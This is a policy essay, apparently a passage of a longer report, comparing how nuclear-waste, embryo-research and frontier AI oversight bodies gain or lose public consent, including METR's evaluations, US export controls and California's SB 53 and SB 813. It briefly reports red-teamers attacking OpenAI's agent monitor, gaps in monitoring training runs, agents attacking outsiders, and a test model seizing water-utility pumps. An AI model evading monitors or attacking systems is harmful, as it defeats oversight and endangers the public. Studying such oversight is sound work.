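Several features that seem important are common to both the bodies that kept public consent and those that lost it. Nuclear companies or their customers paid for the work in Sweden, Finland and the United States. Clinics pay most of the HFEA's costs, while EFSA and the French council had public budgets and still lost critics' trust. Industry money may be harmful, but it does not separate these successes from these failures. A vote by elected politicians does not separate them either, since Congress voted for Yucca Mountain more than once. Published dissent also appears in both groups, and Nevada received federal money to check the government's science.

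The right to refuse distinguishes the cases better. Swedish and Finnish councils could refuse and expect the decision to stand. In Britain nobody had to use IVF or work on embryos, and Parliament could have banned the research. Congress overrode Nevada's objection about three months after the governor made it. Warnock's limit and Sweden's risk standard applied wherever scientists or engineers worked, whereas the Americans wrote a standard for one mountain. When experts in Sweden disagreed about copper, the company had to produce more evidence before proceeding.

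### How far to trust the comparison

Six cases are too few to rule out coincidence. If a researcher checked ten features, each equally likely to be present or absent in any given body, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one appeared in all three successes and in none of the three failures. With 20 features, the chance would be about 27%. Sweden and Finland also use much the same burial method, so they are barely independent cases. Calling EFSA a failure is debatable because it still does its job.

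Greater trust in authorities probably helped in Sweden and Finland, which *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) calls "consensus-driven high-trust societies". But trust can't be the whole explanation, because Swedes drove SKB away from its early sites and rejected it in two referendums.

Americans have also consented to risky technology when they had some power over it. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, challenged plans for genetic research at Harvard and MIT. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, a review board of researchers, doctors, officials and other citizens held public meetings twice a week that autumn. The city could have banned the research if the board had failed to produce acceptable rules. The board's rules went further than the federal guidelines by requiring local inspections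 and a biohazards committee. The city council adopted them unanimously in February 1977.

Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and Aidinoff and Kaiser give the public process some of the credit. Its two famous universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the episode at least shows that local scrutiny does not necessarily drive a technology away. It also involved a technical risk, in a country with less trust than the Nordic countries.

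Jobs and money are another possible explanation. Östhammar and Eurajoki already depended on nuclear power stations, and their residents knew the industry. Kari (2020) found that neither economic dependence nor familiarity was enough to explain local acceptance in Eurajoki. Residents also considered their relationship with the company and the project's effect on the community's well-being.

The 1987 law offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object. Nevada refused. In Sweden, the reactor owners agreed to invest about 2 billion kronor in the municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn before SKB chose between them, with three quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. This arrangement made the payment look less like a bribe for accepting the waste.

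Who holds the veto also matters. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, generally supported the project, while the state of Nevada fought it. If the United States had given the final say to the county, as Sweden gave it to the municipality, Yucca Mountain might now be an example of local consent. A dangerous AI model creates some risk for everyone an attacker could reach with it, wherever they live, so applying a local veto to AI would require deciding whose refusal counts.

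The embryo limit is also difficult to transfer to AI because it did not depend on an estimate of risk. An embryo does not become dangerous on its fifteenth day, so nobody had to estimate the probability of a disaster to choose the limit. People who disagreed about whether it was morally right could still agree on whether a laboratory had broken it. An AI regulator could set a similarly clear limit on the computing power used to train a model, which is also fairly easy to measure. But the limit would be useful only if computing power remained a good guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Parliament could keep the 14-day limit unchanged for more than thirty years, whereas a limit on computing power might need revising every year, and each revision would reopen the question of who had the right to set it.

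## How AI oversight arrangements fare on public consent

Many bodies now set limits on frontier AI or advise on them. AI companies invite outside evaluators, the US government tests models before release, and Britain and other countries have technical institutes. California has passed SB 53, on disclosure, and SB 813, on independent verification. The European Union and the United Nations have each created a panel of scientists. Most of these arrangements are less than two years old, and none has yet survived an unwelcome decision, a serious error and a change of government. The direct evidence about them comes from a few months of events, and the rest is inferred from older fields such as nuclear waste and embryo research.

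| Arrangement | Who sets the risk threshold | Who pays the assessors | What the public sees | Who can object | What happens after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluators | The company | Mainly donors, in METR's case | The evaluator's report, with redactions | The evaluator, by publishing criticism | The company decides what to change |
| US federal testing | Federal officials, with a classified benchmark | The federal government | The president's order, but not the framework | Companies, in private or in court | Officials lift or keep the restriction |
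| UK AI Security Institute | The company | Taxpayers | Whatever findings the institute publishes | Companies, by refusing access | The institute can publicise a flaw but can't order a repair |
| SB 53 | The company, for catastrophes the law defines | The company, which assesses itself | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | The state attorney general and whistleblowers | The company must report serious incidents and may face a fine |
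| SB 813 | State criteria cover the verifiers, not the models | The company under assessment | The criteria, and yearly reports on verifiers' methods and funding | Interested groups, while the state drafts the criteria | The state can suspend a verifier |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Act in outline, companies in detail | Mainly the EU | Panel members' declared interests | Companies, before the Commission and in court | The Commission can demand changes or withdrawal |
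| UN scientific panel | Nobody | The UN and its members | An annual report | Governments, in a yearly dialogue | The next report can correct the last |

### Evaluators invited by companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees, and Landemore and Tang record that Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous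 self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Сизов's Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes the company as saying it cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

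The first results were uncomfortable for Anthropic. On 5 November, two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's calls for restraint with METR's second finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before. METR would not have published either finding if it existed only to flatter Anthropic.

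Inviting outside evaluators has also led to fixes. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The best argument for inviting evaluators is that no regulator had the access needed to find that gap.

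The main weakness of METR's review of Anthropic is that readers can't see much of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the fixed categories it had described three weeks earlier. It said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which would be reasonable whether it wanted the field to slow down or wanted to stay ahead. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence means.

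That makes METR's own independence more important. METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026 and says that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No", arguing that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

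Anthropic's stated criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet them better than another of the chosen evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, which formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell Claude to large companies. That business is a small part of Accenture's income, but people looking for a conflict of interest will easily find one in it.

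An evaluator that can lose access might soften a report to keep that access, and nobody outside would know. But a company that expelled METR after a harsh report would attract far more attention than the report did. Majone thought Germany's ministers rarely overruled the Cartel Office because doing so would also attract attention. This protection works only while journalists and rivals are watching, and it is weakest against small pressures, such as a company taking longer to answer an evaluator's questions.

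The number of qualified evaluators is also small. METR is partnering with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If a company and these two bodies all reached the same view of a model, the public might take that as three independent opinions when it was mostly one. People who already suspect that AI safety experts form a closed circle would find some support in METR's list of partners.

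### Federal testing in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order required the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify, and then give the government early access to it. By its own terms, the order created no mandatory licence.

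Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic", and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that they returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration let it launch the model widely.

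The process behind the ban was hard to follow even for Anthropic. The company said it had tested the model with officials, who assured it the model was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and that nobody had reported an evaluation led by experts. In early August the White House finished the framework and briefed the largest companies, but would not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without reading the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this.

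There is a respectable case for what the government did. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and Congress had given no agency the job of dealing with such a model. Officials acted within days and lifted the restriction within three weeks. The decision came from an elected administration, whereas METR has no electoral mandate. Keeping the benchmark classified is also defensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

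The government can keep the test questions secret and still disclose who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal. Without that information, people rely on what they already believe about the government. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, warned that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, perhaps including changes to what a model will say. Both were describing hypothetical abuses, and their point was that outsiders would not find out if these happened.

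The critics came from all sides, unlike in most American arguments about AI. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the order a de facto licensing regime that companies could not refuse. The Cato Institute wrote of a "licensing system in disguise". Just Security, a law and policy journal, had expected the courts to stop any permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. Export controls already had a statutory basis, so the administration could use them to get much the same result without a permit scheme.

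All this is direct evidence that a closed process makes companies and policy experts suspicious, but not that it has the same effect on the public, who may hardly have noticed. The arrangement is also unlikely to outlast the people who created it. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, and a successor would have no published rules to defend.

### Public technical institutes

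Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell and no donors to please. Companies, rather than the institute, decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institute tells them and sometimes the public what its tests have found. It therefore has little power, and few people can accuse it of grabbing more. It has also been candid about its own agents' attacks on outsiders.

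The body only gives advice, which companies may ignore. This is its best defence, but it also makes its good reputation weak evidence of public consent. If Parliament gave it the power to block models, its reputation for competence would help at first, but the public would in effect be judging a new body.

The British institute's access to models depends on invitations from companies. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists it and its American counterpart among the outside testers of an OpenAI model, and reports that the longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. That might be long enough to find a way past a model's safeguards but too short to learn how the model behaves over months of use. A company that disliked the findings could offer less time with its next model or no access at all.

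The institute's narrow remit is another problem. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes AI systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for discipline and scan faces in public places. The committee found that many regulators deal with parts of this but no single body co-ordinates them, and it asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. British critics of GM crops complained about the same kind of gap in responsibility.

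The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, faces an extra difficulty because it is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Five weeks later it imposed the export controls on Anthropic. A company deciding how much to show the department's testers now has to consider what the rest of the department might do with the results. American aviation has long partly addressed this problem by having accident investigators work for a separate board that cannot punish anyone, which gives airlines more reason to be frank with them.

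### California's two laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report on each new frontier model. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe enough. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and members of the public can also report incidents.

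The main strength of this approach is that it requires little trust. A reader who thinks Anthropic is sincere and one who thinks it is running a protection racket can use the same document to check whether the company kept its promises. The law also takes nothing away from users, so it gives them no reason to resent it. In the Mythos and Fable episode, critics had no comparable document to hold the government to.

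However, a company can comply with SB 53 while promising very little, since it chooses its own threshold. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with these duties. A disclosure law also doesn't provide investigators. After the agent incidents of summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate. California has mandatory reporting but little power to investigate.

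SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is meant to supply outside verifiers. Many descriptions of it are out of date because legislators changed the bill substantially. An early version would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved organisation had certified their models. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome. Hiring a verifier is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office notes in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

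The law requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". Verifiers must have technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. Each year they must report on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. If they redact something, they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers who mislead it, lose their independence or have poor cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

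This is a sensible foundation. If a legislature later makes audits compulsory, it will have a list of auditors, a set of standards and some years of reports to work with. The state Senate approved the final version 37 to 0, so it may survive a change of governor.

The weak point is how verifiers are paid. A company may pay its verifier at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Even if every contract follows this rule, a verifier can lose money by writing a harsh report. Suppose it earns its income from five developers, each paying $2 million a year. If a harsh report drives one of them to a more lenient verifier, it loses a fifth of its income.

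An experiment on pollution in India suggests how much auditors' independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as within the limit, and the plants polluted less. These changes came together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown, and testing a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke. Still, SB 813 leaves out both random assignment and central payment, though the agency could still add repeat checks.

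SB 813 gives the public a modest role. Working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", so it could hear mainly from AI companies and safety experts, who already dominate the debate.

### The European and UN panels

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a scientific panel some influence over a product. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under a code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, companies define what level of risk they consider acceptable. The panel's independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete danger across the EU. The Commission can then examine the model, demand changes and eventually order the company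 to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and companies can challenge a fine in court.

The designers seem to have learned from the troubles of the European Food Safety Authority. Panel members must publish their interests, and the law separates those who raise the alarm from those who decide how to respond. The designers also avoided a similar deadlock to the one over GM imports, since the Commission only has to inform a board of national representatives before it acts on an alert, with no vote from which ministers could abstain.

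That is efficient, but it again leaves the Commission to decide alone, this time by design. If it withdraws a popular model, national politicians will be free to complain about Brussels, as they did for decades about GM soya. An alert must include reasons, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. The GM dispute supports only a cautious guess about how Europeans would react, because they are more used to the Commission regulating technology companies than they were to its approving crops.

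The UN's arrangement has the widest membership and the least power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, which is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence, but the panel does not recommend policies, set thresholds or inspect companies. Most countries have no frontier developer and no institute of their own, so a shared account of the evidence that doesn't come from the US government or a company has some value for them.

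The panel's weakness showed as soon as the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The vote was 117 countries to two, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are, voted against. The panel needs to understand those developers, so broad international support does not help much without US support.

### A 60-day delay, handled in two ways

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on 1 March. A government team tests it on a copy of a water utility's network, and it takes control of the pumps in 6 of 20 attempts. In 20 attempts run by the company's testers, it never succeeds. The government team had given the model a stolen password, while the company's testers made it break in without one. Both results are correct, and the experts disagree about how often a real attacker would have a password. The government decides to delay the release until 30 April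 so that water utilities can strengthen their defences.

In a closed process, an official phones the company, which then announces a limited release "at the government's request". People become suspicious the same day, because a rival released a similar model in February. Perhaps the rival's model failed to reach the pumps, nobody tested it, or the rival's chief executive gets on better with the president.

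A longer record of such decisions wouldn't clear this up. Suppose officials examined ten models from each of two companies and delayed six from one and two from the other. If all 20 models were equally dangerous and officials picked eight to delay at random, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. A fair process would also produce a gap if one company's models really were more dangerous. Outsiders can't tell favouritism from chance or good judgement unless they know the reasons for the delays.

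By the middle of April, people are asking what the company has offered in return for its release date. On 30 April, the model goes on sale without explanation. The government can't show that the delay was worthwhile without revealing its secret test, and the next developer doesn't learn what it would have to do to pass.

The suspicions about favouritism and bargaining have some basis in observation, since they are close to what critics said in the summer of 2026. The account of what people would conclude after a quiet delay is an inference drawing on the European focus groups, whose members took unexplained reassurance as a sign that officials had something to hide.

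The decision could instead belong to a five-member statutory commission. On 1 March it votes three to two for the delay, which takes effect immediately. It publishes both sets of results, the legal basis for the order, and the majority's reason for thinking that stolen passwords are common. The two dissenters write that someone with a password can break into almost any network, so the test measured the water company's security more than it measured the model. The commission sends the details of the attack to a court in a sealed annex. The company appeals within a week, and by late March a judge rules on whether the commission kept to its statute and considered the company's evidence. The order lapses on 30 April unless a majority votes for a new one on fresh evidence.

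This sequence could partly satisfy both sides of the autumn's argument over Anthropic's leaked bill. Mowshowitz would get a formal way for the government to act first, to replace the improvised one officials used on Fable. Companies that fear abuse would get a hearing within weeks, though a start-up with one product might go out of business before it could benefit from winning.

People would still be suspicious, but of different things. If one party appointed all three members of the majority, the vote would look political however good the reasons were. The sealed annex would bother people who distrust both judges and officials. The company would quote the dissent in its advertisements, and research on public reactions to disagreement among scientists suggests that this would reduce trust in the commission somewhat at first. An expiry date can also become a formality. If the commission renewed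 its orders every 60 days for two years, critics would be right to call them permanent.

With this commission, however, people could check these suspicions. Anyone could count how often members voted with the party that appointed them, how many orders the commission renewed and how many the courts struck down. A few months after the delay, the commission could report how many water companies had fixed the weakness and whether anyone had attacked them with a stolen password. If the majority turned out to be wrong, two of the five members would have said so at the time. Critics could then blame the majority's judgement without concluding that the whole commission was dishonest or incompetent.

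No AI regulator has yet worked in this way, so the case for it rests on examples from other fields. The Warnock committee printed its dissents, and its 14-day limit on embryo research lasted. In Sweden, a court and a regulator disagreed in public about copper canisters for nuclear waste, and the project continued. Both had years to win people over, while a commission on AI would have to write defensible reasons in days. It would also have to do so when people were losing something they used at work, which neither of the earlier cases involved.

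In the United States, a president could now dismiss the commission's members, including the two dissenters, and members who feared dismissal might keep their doubts to themselves. The published reasons, the appeal and the expiry date depend less on members keeping their jobs. If the president dismissed all five members on 2 March, anyone could still read the published order, the court could still hear the company's appeal, and the delay would still end on 30 April.
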